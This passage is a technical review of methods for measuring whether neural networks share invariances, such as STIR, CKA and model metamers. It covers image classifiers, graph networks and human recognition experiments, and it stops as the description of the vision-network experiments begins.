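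The lower score correctly reflects that A responds to a change that B ignores. However, the score also depends on how much the second number varies among the metamers. If that variance were four times as large, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.71, so 0.71 isn't the share of B's invariances that A has.

### Why not compare the two networks directly?

Researchers more often apply CKA to two networks' representations of the same ordinary pictures. This is simpler and requires no metamers, but Nanda and colleagues give three reasons why it cannot measure shared invariance.

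CKA measures whether two networks arrange a set of pictures in a similar way, so it has to allow for differences between the networks, such as the order of their neurons. Invariance instead concerns how a single network responds to two versions of the same picture. The network is invariant if its two representations are equal, and checking this requires no such allowance because both come from the same neurons.

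Direct comparison also never changes the input, whereas an invariance is a claim about what happens when the input changes. Nanda and colleagues point to a central result from research on causality, that observation alone cannot establish the effects of interventions. In the three-number example, a million more inputs with equal first and second numbers would still give a CKA of 1. The difference between A and B appears only when someone changes the second number but not the first. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) finds the same problem in image networks, where correlations between features within a picture make networks look much more similar than they are. It also proposes inverting images as the remedy.

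The third argument is that sharing invariances has a direction, as the constant network described earlier illustrates, while CKA gives the same number whichever network comes first. (In practice, STIR with linear CKA cannot score a constant target. Subtracting the column averages leaves only zeros, and the formula then divides zero by zero.)

The argument about direction applies to CKA but not to every measure of similarity. Kornblith and colleagues also consider linear regression, which measures how well one network's activations predict the other's, and the result can depend on which network is used to predict the other. But regression wouldn't help in the three-number example. B's single number predicts both of A's numbers perfectly, because they are equal in the data, and A's numbers also predict B's. Even a directional measure needs changed inputs, so the argument about intervention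 matters more than the one about direction.

If the first two numbers are always equal in use, the difference between A and B is harmless, and CKA may be the more relevant measure. Robustness researchers, however, study inputs that break such regularities, such as a picture of a car with its windscreen missing. STIR reveals differences on such inputs, but it also counts differences on noise-like pictures that a deployed system might never receive.

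### Tests on CIFAR-10 networks

Nanda and colleagues tested STIR on pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair started from different random weights. One pair had standard training, another had adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 1, and a mixed pair had one network of each kind. The scores below are for the second-to-last layer, computed on 1,000 training pictures and averaged over five runs. "Agreement" is the share of metamers to which both networks gave the same class.

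| Reference | Target | STIR | Worst-case STIR | CKA on ordinary pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, second network | Standard, first network | 0.605 | 0.085 | 0.967 | 52.1% |
| Standard, first network | Standard, second network | 0.562 | 0.064 | 0.967 | 34.7% |
| Adversarial, second network | Adversarial, first network | 0.934 | 0.096 | 0.937 | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, first network | Adversarial, second network | 0.939 | 0.078 | 0.937 | 90.1% |
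| Standard | Adversarial | 0.405 | 0.054 | 0.536 | 14.0% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 0.509 | 0.070 | 0.536 | 55.5% |

CKA is slightly higher for the standard pair than for the adversarially trained pair, but STIR is much lower. Two standard networks can evidently represent ordinary photographs in almost the same way while ignoring quite different changes to them.

No independent measurement of shared invariance exists to check STIR against, so Nanda and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They expected two adversarially trained networks to share more invariances because the training had made both insensitive to the same small changes. They also compared the networks' predictions. If the target ignores the same changes as the reference, the two should usually give a metamer the same class, and agreement was much higher where STIR was high. This second check is more convincing because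 it uses the networks' decisions and doesn't involve CKA. But the relation is only rough, since swapping the reference and target in the standard pair changed agreement by 17 percentage points and STIR by only 0.04.

As a further check, they generated "controversial stimuli", pictures that stay close to the original in one network's representation but move far from it in the other's. They reasoned that such pictures should be harder to make if two networks share many invariances, and measured the difficulty by the average ℓ2 distance from the original pictures. As expected, the distance was larger for the adversarial pair (17.1 and 16.2 in the two directions) than for the standard pair (about 8.6 in both).

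In the mixed pair, a higher STIR did not come with a larger distance. STIR was 0.405 and the distance was 19.3 when the adversarially trained network was the target, compared with 0.509 and 7.4 when the standard network was the target. A likely explanation is that an adversarially trained network responds weakly to small changes of any kind, so it takes a larger change to move its representation, regardless of what the reference network ignores. The same effect could also explain the large distances in the adversarial pair, so this check only weakly supports STIR.

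### The worst case

The standard procedure uses whichever metamer the search happens to reach. Nanda and colleagues also define a worst-case version, which looks for a metamer that the target represents as differently as possible from the original. It adds a second term to the loss:

L_adv(x′) = ‖m1(x′) − m1(x)‖ − ‖m2(x′) − m2(x)‖

Lowering this loss pulls the reference's representations together and pushes the target's apart. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. In the three-number example, with B as the reference, the search could make the second number vary so widely that A's score approaches 0. With A as the reference, the search couldn't lower B's score if the match was exact, because a metamer for A always keeps the number that B uses.

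All six worst-case scores for the ResNet18 networks were below 0.1, including those of the adversarially trained pair. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the worst-case version is too pessimistic to be useful for comparing networks, and they used the standard version in their remaining experiments.

That choice makes sense for ranking pairs, but it limits what a high STIR score can show. A score of 0.93 means that the target's representations stay similar under the changes that a search from random starts typically finds. The target may still respond strongly to other changes that the reference ignores, and the worst-case search evidently found many of them. These exceptions could matter more than the average to someone relying on an updated network to behave like the old one.

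The near-zero scores may also be partly due to the loss itself. Nanda and colleagues state that the pictures it produces still have similar representations in the reference network, but the formula alone doesn't ensure this. The loss still falls if a step worsens the match in the reference network by 1 and moves the target network's representation by 2. A worst-case score is therefore meaningful only if a separate check confirms that the pictures' representations match well in the reference network.

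### Does the direction of the score follow robustness?

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the two directions reflects which network is more robust. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and two with adversarial training, using one search step per adversarial example for one network and ten for the other. More steps usually produce harder examples. Under attacks within an ℓ2 radius of 1, the ten-step network classified 51.5% of pictures correctly, the one-step network 34.6% and the standard network none.

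They predicted that STIR would be higher when the more robust network is the reference. That network's metamers should involve changes that are generally irrelevant, so another network would probably ignore them too. A less robust network's metamers may involve changes that a better network should respond to.

| Reference | Target: ten-step | Target: one-step | Target: standard |
|---|---|---|---|
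| Ten-step | – | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| One-step | 0.86 | – | 0.52 |
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.34 | – |

The prediction held for all three pairs, with scores of 0.93 against 0.86, 0.51 against 0.41, and 0.52 against 0.34. The mixed ResNet18 pair in the earlier test shows the same order. One sentence in the paper's discussion of that pair reverses the two directions, but both tables agree. CKA on ordinary pictures gives only one number per pair (0.89, 0.56 and 0.64), so it can't show which network is more robust.

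Three pairs drawn from the same three networks are not much evidence. The difference in STIR scores also didn't follow the gap in robustness. It was largest between the one-step and standard networks, at 0.18, and only 0.10 between the ten-step and standard networks, which had a larger gap in accuracy under attack. The more robust networks were also less accurate on ordinary pictures (80.4% for the ten-step network, 87.2% for the one-step and 95.0% for the standard), so the experiment cannot separate the effects of greater robustness and lower accuracy.

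### What STIR inherits from linear CKA

STIR avoids the main problem with comparing two networks on ordinary pictures, but it still uses CKA for the final score. Any change in the target's representations that doesn't affect CKA therefore doesn't affect STIR either.

The three-number example can show this if we choose other values for the second number. We can change that number because B is the reference and A is the target.

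| New second number in the metamers | STIR(A \| B) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrelated with the first, same variance | 0.71 |
| Uncorrelated with the first, four times the variance | 0.24 |
| 0 for every input | 1 |
| The original value with its sign reversed | 1 |

At least some of A's representations change in each of the four cases, and all of them change in the two cases with a perfect score. Replacing the second number with 0 changes only the scale of the similarities among the four inputs, and reversing its sign is a reflection, neither of which affects CKA.

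Kornblith and colleagues had good reason to ignore rotations and reflections when comparing two networks, because the neurons of different networks have no common order. That reason doesn't apply to STIR, because both sets of representations come from the same target, so each neuron can be compared with itself. Suppose a network has one neuron for each of ten classes, and the metamers make it represent every cat as a dog, every dog as a frog, and so on through all ten. This only reorders the neurons, so STIR would be 1 even though every decision had changed. The agreement check would detect a case this extreme, which is a good reason to report agreement alongside STIR.

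Subtracting the column averages causes a similar problem. If the metamers all contain leftover noise from their random starts, and that noise shifts all of the target's representations by the same amount, the subtraction removes the shift from the score. STIR would then be high even though the noise changes the target's representations.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) examines a related problem. A dataset has a symmetry if some transformation leaves it the same overall. For example, rotating every picture does this when all orientations are equally common. Moving a network's whole code along such a symmetry doesn't affect how well it can support tasks that respect the symmetry. But it can change the similarities between representations, which are guaranteed to stay the same for all inputs only if the move amounts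 to a rotation or reflection of the representation. CKA is computed from these similarities, so it can give a low score to two codes that are equally useful for those tasks.

Their simplest example has four neurons, each of which responds most strongly to its own preferred direction on a circle. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. The example can be adapted to STIR by assuming that the metamers turn every input by the same angle. If one input starts at each neuron's preferred direction and all four turn by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and CKA between the old and new representations is about 0.82. If they turn by 90 degrees, each input activates the next neuron along, which only reorders the neurons, and CKA is 1. The larger change gets the higher score, although the network represents every input differently in both cases. Metamers made from separate random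 starts are unlikely to all turn by the same angle, so this failure may be rare in practice.

CKA can also miss a change because it gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most. Suppose a target represents inputs with two uncorrelated numbers, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. Replacing the second with unrelated values of the same variance lowers CKA only to 0.9999. If the target's decisions depend on the second number, STIR could be almost perfect while many decisions change. Small changes also have little effect on CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of language models, derives a limit on how much CKA can fall. The limit's main term grows with the square of the change, so a change one tenth as large has a limit about one hundredth as high.

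The opposite error, a low score despite nearly identical representations, is possible too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take two identical sets of representations and move part of one set further and further away in a single direction. They prove that CKA then approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖average of S‖² / average of ‖x‖²] × √d

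where S is the part that stays in place, ρ is its share of the set, x stands for any representation in the original set and d is the effective number of directions in which the set varies. The result also covers a single outlier, in which case S can be that one point. Suppose a STIR test uses 1,000 pictures and the target represents 999 metamers exactly like their originals. If the remaining representation has a typical length at first, d is 100 and the metamer moves that representation extremely far away, the score approaches 1/999 × 1 × 10, or about 0.01.

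Davari and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They took its representations of 10,000 training images and moved those of one class away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell close to 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could raise or lower all of these scores, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5% in one case and 85.4% in the other.

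These experiments involve deliberate manipulation, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may never encounter the transformations they describe. But outliers seem more likely in STIR than in an ordinary comparison, because the target processes artificial images unlike those it was trained on. The worst-case version pushes the target's representations as far apart as possible, so it may produce outliers almost by design.

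The score also depends on the number of pictures. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of features grows relative to the number of examples. For two unrelated sets with p independent features of equal variance and n examples, the score is roughly p/(n + p). With the 512 features of ResNet18's second-to-last layer and 1,000 pictures, the score would be 0.34. The features of trained networks usually vary in far fewer directions, which lowers this figure. The worst-case scores below 0.1 suggest that the inflation was small in the CIFAR-10 tests. A corrected version of CKA removes most of the bias and would be safer for wide layers or small samples.

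*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA close to 0, for instance because one scales or duplicates its features differently. This fault matters less for STIR, which compares the target only with itself, so both sets of representations have the same scaling and duplicates. A duplicated feature still counts more than once towards the score, though.

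*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tests whether the results of inversion-based comparisons depend heavily on CKA by using linear CKA and three other similarity measures. The first alternative finds the rotation that brings two sets of representations closest together and measures the remaining distance. The second checks whether each picture has the same ten nearest neighbours in both sets, and the third compares the overall shape of the two sets. The paper uses a variant of STIR that starts from a photograph of a different class and compares the two networks' representations of the resulting pictures with each other.

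By all four measures, networks trained for greater robustness were more similar on the inverted pictures, for ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. The higher scores of adversarially trained pairs are therefore probably not an artefact of CKA. The exact values are less certain, since some measures gave lower similarity than earlier work with CKA had reported. All four measures also ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of scale, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors caused by ignoring them.

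A single score also doesn't show which pictures are responsible for it. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling et al., 2023) proposes a measure that gives each input its own score, which would help to distinguish a few outliers from a moderate change across the whole set. For STIR, both representations of a picture come from the same network, so researchers could use an even simpler measure and calculate ‖m2(x′) − m2(x)‖ / ‖m2(x)‖ for every picture. The metamers already have to pass this test in the reference network. Unlike CKA, this distance is sensitive to rotations, reflections and shifts of the representations. It would need a baseline, such as the distance between randomly chosen pictures, to show whether a given value is large or small for that network.

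## What makes two networks share invariances?

Nanda and colleagues varied the random starting weights, training pictures, architecture and training method of image classifiers in turn, and used STIR to measure how much the networks ignored the same changes to an input. They describe their findings as initial results. The networks were small, every score comes from CIFAR-10 pictures, and several comparisons involve a single pair of networks.

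### Starting weights and depth

Training the same architecture twice on the same pictures produces different weights, because each run starts from new random ones. Nanda and colleagues scored how far two such ResNet18 networks shared invariances at each layer. They did the same for two VGG16 networks, an older design whose layers follow one another in sequence, and fitted a straight line to each set of scores. With standard training, the networks shared more invariances in their early layers than in their late ones, so the lines sloped downwards. The lines were nearly flat with adversarial training, and the scores were high in all layers. The deeper ResNet34 and VGG19 showed the same pattern.

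Some of the downward slope probably comes from the metamers themselves. Metamers from early layers are nearly copies of the original pictures, so almost any target will represent them much like the originals. A high score in an early layer may therefore mean only that there are few invariances to share.

Adversarial training keeps metamers from late layers closer to the original pictures. Engstrom and colleagues found this even when the search started from an unrelated photograph, and even for kinds of pictures absent from training. A metamer that resembles its original should be easier for a second network to represent correctly.

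Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though, because when the reference was adversarially trained, a standard network scored far lower in the earlier tests than a second adversarially trained network. The target also has to tolerate the remaining differences between the metamer and the original, and adversarial training makes a network more tolerant of small differences.

### Training data

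Nanda and colleagues also compared a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten. The two networks again shared more invariances in the early layers, and adversarial training substantially increased sharing in every layer. Two networks can therefore ignore many of the same changes without learning the same classes. Their late layers should still differ somewhat, because a network with 100 classes needs distinctions that a ten-class network can drop.

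In the simulated updates described earlier, shared invariance between successive versions levelled off as the training set grew, with both standard and adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues conclude that adding data has diminishing returns for shared invariance.

Each step added 5,000 pictures, so the proportional increase shrank as the training set grew. The first step doubled the set, from 5,000 pictures to 10,000, while the last enlarged it by an eighth, from 40,000 to 45,000. The later versions may have been more alike simply because their training sets were more alike. Repeating the experiment but doubling the training set at each step would separate the two explanations.

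### Architecture

To compare architectures, the team trained ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19 with two random starts each, once with standard and once with adversarial training. They then computed STIR between the second-to-last layers. The two ResNets shared many invariances when both had the same kind of training, but fewer when one had standard training and the other adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, even a ResNet and a VGG shared many invariances.

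Nanda and colleagues associate the high scores among ResNets with residual connections, which VGG networks lack. Comparing these two families provides only weak evidence for this, because they also differ in other ways, such as the layers just before the final classification. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet and leaving the rest of the design unchanged would be a more direct test.

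In these experiments, the training method mattered more than the architecture. CKA on ordinary pictures was uniformly high for networks with the same kind of training, so it couldn't have shown the differences among them.

### Equally robust networks with different invariances

If adversarial training makes networks share invariances, it may do so by making them robust. Any other method that produces equally robust networks should then have the same effect. Nanda and colleagues tested this with three methods. Standard adversarial training lowers the error on attacked pictures. TRADES lowers the error on ordinary pictures and penalizes changes in the network's predictions within the norm ball. MART uses a similar penalty but gives more weight to pictures the network gets wrong.

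The ResNet18 networks, one trained with each method, had similar accuracies to one another on ordinary images and on attacked ones, but they shared invariances only moderately, with fitted lines around 0.5. Two networks given standard adversarial training from different random starts scored much higher, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result. The methods apparently reach similar robustness in different ways.

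This finding did not hold equally for all pairs and architectures. The pair trained with TRADES and standard adversarial training scored higher than the other pairs. On VGG16, scores were much higher overall, although the networks trained with standard adversarial training and MART still shared less. The paper also reports β, the setting that balances accuracy against robustness in TRADES and MART, as 0.1 in the main text but 1.0 in the appendix, so it is unclear how strongly the two methods penalised unstable predictions.

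Equal robustness may not guarantee equal invariances. The training methods constrain how a network responds to small changes around its training pictures, within an ℓ2 radius of 1 in these experiments. A search that starts from random noise can end well outside that radius, where two networks that satisfy the same constraint near real pictures can still ignore different changes.

### The claim that robust networks converge

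In the same year, *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, by Haydn Jones and three coworkers, made the much broader claim that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. The universality hypothesis is the idea that all networks trained for a task learn similar features, and Jones's team proposed a version that applies only to robust networks. If they are right, someone who works out how one robust network recognises objects also learns something about all the others.

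Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, explains the method with two imaginary networks, one that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails. CKA rates the networks as similar because ears and tails usually appear together.

To separate the two features, the method takes a target picture, such as a cat, and a starting picture from another class, such as a toucan. It changes the toucan in up to 2,000 small steps to make its representation in the second-to-last layer match the cat's, and keeps the best match. With the tail network, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. Adding ears would not bring the representation closer to the cat's, so the method leaves them out. The ear network then detects no ears in the picture, which reveals the difference between the networks.

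Jones compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between them was 0.67 on ordinary photographs. Similarity was much lower on the inverted pictures, but it rose as the networks became more robust.

STIR and the Jones method differ in their final step, although Jones describes STIR as the same measure, developed independently. STIR compares the target only with itself, whereas the Jones method compares the two networks with each other, so its score also reflects how each network arranges the pictures. Suppose two networks compute the same two numbers from every input, but one multiplies the first number by 10. They ignore exactly the same changes, so STIR is 1 in both directions. If the two numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, the Jones method gives 0.71. A low Jones score therefore doesn't prove that two networks have different invariances. The drop in score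 from ordinary to inverted pictures is better evidence, because differences in arrangement should lower the scores for both kinds of picture.

Jones also reports that making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, at any level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, however, a standard ResNet18 scored higher when the reference was another standard ResNet18 than when it was an adversarially trained one. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different datasets and the standard pair's shared architecture may have raised its score. But the CIFAR-10 result makes it doubtful that robust networks resemble all other networks more closely in every setting.

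### A re-test on three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues tested the modified hypothesis on ImageNet1k (the usual 1,000-class ImageNet), ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset) and CIFAR-10. They used seven architectures for ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet100. They varied the ℓ2 radius in adversarial training from 0 (standard training) to 3 for the ImageNet datasets and from 0 to 1 for CIFAR-10. They compared only networks trained on the same dataset with the same radius.

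More robust networks had more similar representations of inverted pictures on every dataset and by every measure. Their predictions for these pictures were also more alike on ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10.

*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) found the same trend with a different method, a variant of CKA that examines how networks represent images at a small scale. Similarity between architectures again increased with the radius used in adversarial training. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend is a by-product of inversion.

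Results were less consistent for ordinary pictures. On ImageNet1k, more robust networks had more similar representations, as Jones's team had found. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the measure that compares each picture's nearest neighbours showed a significant relationship with robustness. Similarity was high at every radius on ImageNet100 and much lower on CIFAR-10.

The uneven quality of the CIFAR-10 networks may have contributed to this. At a radius of 1, their accuracy ranged from 57.5% for one architecture to 86.1% for another. ResNet18's accuracy also rose from 81.9% at a radius of 0.25 to 90.3% at 0.5, although a larger radius normally lowers accuracy. The networks could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to robustness.

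Klabunde and colleagues made each inverted picture by changing a starting picture in only three steps, compared with up to 2,000 in the Jones method. For standard networks, the results looked almost exactly like the starting pictures. This could be because standard networks can match a representation with changes a person barely sees, as previous work has shown, or because the search stopped before reaching a close match. The paper doesn't report how close the matches were. If they were worse for standard networks than for robust ones, that could explain part of the increase in similarity.

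### Why predictions on ordinary pictures agreed less

Klabunde and colleagues found that average agreement between networks on ordinary pictures fell as robustness increased. This suggests that robust networks are not universal in a strict sense, because they would then nearly always give the same answer.

The ear and tail networks help to explain how agreement can rise on inverted pictures and fall on ordinary ones. Both networks answer "cat" for an ordinary photograph of a cat, so they often agree despite using different features, but they disagree on a toucan with a cat's tail. Suppose adversarial training makes both networks use the tail, but one requires a clearer tail than the other. Both will probably answer "cat" for a toucan with an obvious cat's tail, but they will disagree on ordinary photographs in which the tail is hard to see. Agreement on inverted pictures depends mostly on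 which features the networks use, while agreement on ordinary pictures also depends on how each network turns those features into a decision.

Lower accuracy also makes disagreement more likely. On ImageNet1k, ResNet18 and ResNet50 classified 69.8% and 75.8% of pictures correctly after standard training, but only 53.1% and 62.8% after adversarial training with a radius of 3. If the two networks' errors were independent, both would be right on 53% of pictures after standard training and 33% after adversarial training. When both are wrong, their answers may well differ, because each picture has 999 wrong labels.

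Klabunde and colleagues calculated how much agreement the networks' accuracies allow. For the same two architectures, the possible range is 46% to 94% after standard training and 16% to 90% after adversarial training. Across their networks, observed agreement stayed well below the maximum, so differences in accuracy didn't force it to be that low. Relative to the possible range, however, agreement increased with robustness. The team gives this increase little weight because agreement would reach the minimum only if the networks' mistakes overlapped as little as possible, which is unrealistic.

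The fall in agreement is good evidence against strict universality, under which agreement would be near the maximum. It is weaker evidence that robust networks are becoming less alike, because they also make more mistakes, which could itself lower agreement.

### What retraining the classifier changed

Using the ImageNet1k networks with a radius of 3, the team next tested whether the disagreement came from a few pictures that the networks represented differently. They separated the pictures on which two networks agreed from those on which the networks disagreed. By three of the four measures, representations were more similar for the pictures on which the networks disagreed. The nearest-neighbour measure showed the opposite, but the difference was less than one neighbour out of ten.

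That left the final layer, which turns the representation into a class. Suppose two networks represent a picture by the same two numbers, 5.0 as evidence for "cat" and 4.8 as evidence for "dog". The first network's final layer weights both numbers equally, so it answers "cat". The second network's final layer multiplies the dog evidence by 1.1, raising it to 5.28, so it answers "dog". Every similarity measure would still rate the two representations as identical.

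Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layer of each robust network and trained a new one for 30 passes through the ordinary ImageNet1k training pictures, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The new classifiers were less accurate on ordinary pictures and lost some robustness. They agreed with each other more often than either the original robust networks or standard networks did, even though lower accuracy usually reduces agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

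The result shows that robust networks have enough information in common to support similar decisions. The researchers suggest that the original final layers had not finished converging. Earlier layers tend to settle first during training, which may leave the final layer little time to adapt to a stable representation.

However, the experiment also changed the training pictures. The original classifiers learned from attacked pictures and the new ones from ordinary pictures, so agreement may have increased because ordinary pictures lead to more similar classifiers, regardless of how long training lasts. Retraining the final layer on attacked pictures for the same number of passes would help decide between the explanations.

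Klabunde and colleagues recommend using similarity scores to explore networks and checking any conclusion with further experiments. If someone replaced one robust network with another, a high score for shared invariance would not guarantee the same decisions on everyday inputs. The researchers also used only the standard form of adversarial training, so their results, like the high scores between architectures on CIFAR-10, show what happens when the architecture changes but the training method stays the same. The moderate scores for TRADES and MART suggest that robust networks might converge less if the method varied too.

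### Networks that process graphs

Researchers can settle arguments about a network's invariances on photographs by asking people what they see. Nobody perceives some other kinds of data in this way, such as graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between them. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a scientific paper, the links are citations, and a node's features are a list of the words in the paper. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, then assigns the node a class, such as the paper's topic.

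In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made metamers for six graph neural networks on five datasets. They kept each graph's links and replaced every node's features with random values that had the same mean and spread as the originals. They then used a gradient search to adjust the features until the first layer's activations matched those for the original graph. When features could only be 0 or 1, such as whether a word is present, they rounded the values at each step.

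The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how close the new features were to the originals. It is 100% when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0% when they have nothing in common. They also counted how many nodes kept their predicted class. The table gives both figures for four of the networks on three of the datasets.

| Network | Cora: similarity / same class | PubMed: similarity / same class | Squirrel: similarity / same class |
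|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.4% / 96.4% | 22.2% / 99.9% | 5.0% / 84.3% |
| GIN | 10.4% / 97.1% | 19.3% / 99.8% | 2.3% / 90.9% |
| GAT | 15.0% / 95.0% | 41.9% / 99.9% | 32.4% / 81.7% |
| Graphormer | 14.8% / 94.6% | 42.7% / 99.8% | 46.3% / 82.8% |

The networks gave nearly all nodes the same class after most of the features had changed, which Xu and colleagues interpret as extreme invariance. But the high agreement follows largely from the method, because a match in the first layer guarantees a match in the later layers as long as the links stay the same. The percentage of unchanged classes mainly measures how well the search worked, so the low feature similarity is more informative.

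Low similarity is also what the size of the layer would lead one to expect. The paper derives the number of independent directions in which a small change to a node's combined features leaves the layer's output almost the same:

d − r

Here d is the number of features and r is the number of independent directions the layer responds to. A layer can't respond to more independent directions than it has neurons. With 1,000 features and 64 neurons, changes in at least 936 directions don't affect the layer's output, however the network was trained. The search starts from random features, and nothing in it moves them back to their original values in those directions.

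The experimental results are consistent with this account. Widening the hidden layer from 16 to 32 and then 64 neurons consistently reduced the measured invariance. Metamers were closer to the originals on PubMed, which has the fewest features, than on Cora. GAT and Graphormer learn how much weight to give each neighbour, which increases r according to Xu and colleagues. Their metamers also kept more of the original features. Targeting a deeper layer increased the invariance, as it does in image networks.

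Three other changes reduced it: adversarial training, residual connections, and replacing the rectifier with a function that doesn't turn every negative number into zero. Adversarial training gave the most stable improvement.

Whether the invariance is excessive is harder to say. Xu and colleagues write of a gap between graph networks and human intuition, but they tested no people and used cosine similarity as a substitute. Their main score combines the similarity s with the share m of unchanged classes:

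s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − m)

For GCN on Cora, this is 0.114 × 0.964 + 0.886 × 0.036, or about 0.14 out of 1. The score is high when similar features lead to the same class and different features lead to different classes, so it assumes that a large change in the features should change the class. A network that copied its input would get a perfect score. A classifier that identifies a paper's topic from 50 technical terms could be right to ignore every other word, but it would score badly because its metamers would have low similarity.

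The study therefore shows that these networks discard most of the information in their features, but not that they discard anything the task requires. A better test would change words that experts consider decisive for a paper's topic and check whether the network still gave the same answer.

Xu and colleagues also tried to find graphs with different links but the same activations, using GCN and another network, ChebNet. The graphs they found had almost the same links as the originals, yet only about 80% of nodes kept their class. They conclude that such metamers don't exist for these networks. A failed search can't prove this, particularly for links, which are either present or absent and so are hard to adjust in small steps.

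The last experiment tested whether different graph networks have compatible invariances. The researchers trained each of the six networks on PubMed metamers made from every network in turn, including itself, then tested it on the original data. The paper describes a dramatic drop in accuracy for GraphSAGE and calls GAT's metamers the most disruptive, but the effects it reports are much smaller. GraphSAGE reached 76.7% when trained on the original features and 74.7% when trained on GAT's metamers. The lowest accuracy in the experiment was 71.1%, for GAT trained on GraphSAGE's metamers, compared with 75.8% for GAT trained on the original features.

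These figures suggest that a metamer made from one network keeps most of what another needs to learn the task, even though its features look very different from the originals. They don't show that the networks ignore the same changes, because each network was trained from scratch on the metamers. Measuring shared invariance would require giving the metamers to networks already trained on the original data, as STIR does.

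## Do people recognise inputs that a network treats as the same?

People can say what they see in a picture or hear in speech, which allows the direct test that the graph experiments lacked. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers from individual layers of image and speech networks and tested whether people could recognise them. Feather and colleagues extended the test in 2023 with online experiments. The procedure resembles STIR with a person in place of the target network.

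### Making the metamers

The search for a metamer starts from white noise, in which each colour value is random and independent of the others. Feather and colleagues drew these values from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a faintly speckled grey picture. They started from noise to sample the possible metamers as broadly as they could without favouring any kind of object.

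The search then lowers the distance between the two representations, relative to the length of the original one, over 24,000 steps. At first, each step can change the picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1. This limit halves every 3,000 steps, down to 1/128, so the picture can change a lot early on and settle later.

Layers that end in a rectifier complicate the search. Suppose a neuron should reach an activation of 2, but the noise picture gives its rectifier an input of −3. The output is 0 and stays 0 after any small change to the picture, so the neuron's gradient is 0 and can't guide the search. Feather and colleagues therefore treated the slope of the rectifier as 1 everywhere at the layer they wanted to match. The search could then raise the input from −3, past 0, to 2.

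The experiment used separate metamers for successive stages of each network, including seven stages of ResNet50. A photograph enters ResNet50 as 150,528 numbers, which become 802,816 activations at the first stage, 100,352 after the last of four large blocks, and 1,000 class scores at the end. If people recognise the metamers from one stage but not those from the next, the network has lost information between the two stages that people need to recognise the image.

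### Checking the match

Feather and colleagues used a metamer only if the network's responses to it matched those to the original far more closely than expected by chance, and the network assigned both to the same class.

To define chance, they compared the activations for a million random pairs of pictures or sounds from the training data. They used two kinds of correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio, which for the original's activations x and the metamer's activations y is

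10 log₁₀ [ Σx² / Σ(x − y)² ]

A relative distance of 0.05 gives a ratio of 26 decibels, and a closer match gives a higher ratio. A metamer had to fall outside the distribution for random pairs on all three measures.

Random pairs are a useful baseline because the activations for unrelated pictures can be quite similar. In HMAX, an older vision model with hand-designed stages, random pictures had strongly correlated activations at the later stages. A high correlation was therefore weak evidence of a good match, so the researchers used only the signal-to-noise ratio for this model.

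The class condition used 16 categories for pictures and 794 for speech (793 words and one class for clips without speech). Very few candidates met the first condition but failed this one.

The matches were generally close. Feather and colleagues report in their supplementary data that the rank correlation between the final activations for metamers and originals averaged more than 0.99 at 209 of the 219 vision-network stages they studied. The remaining variation in match quality explained very little of the variation in human recognition.

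### Why participants named the metamers

Participants had to name what they saw or heard. This is more lenient than the classical test, in which people judge whether two stimuli are indistinguishable, so a network that fails the naming test would also fail the classical one.

This argument depends on people being able to name the original. In the 16-category lab task, they named 88.8% of ordinary pictures correctly. One wrong answer about a metamer therefore proves little, and the researchers compared average accuracies instead.

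The categories for pictures were also broad. A person who mistook the metamer of a goldfinch for an eagle would still be marked correct, because both are birds. Feather and colleagues note that having only 16 options inflates the scores, since people can do better than chance even on severely distorted pictures. The broad categories and the small number of options both make the test easier, so they cannot explain poor recognition.

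### Ten vision networks

The picture experiments used 25 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle, clock and truck. Each participant saw each of the 400 photographs only once, either unaltered or as a metamer from one stage of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering its original. The picture stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by 300 milliseconds of visual noise, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 icons.

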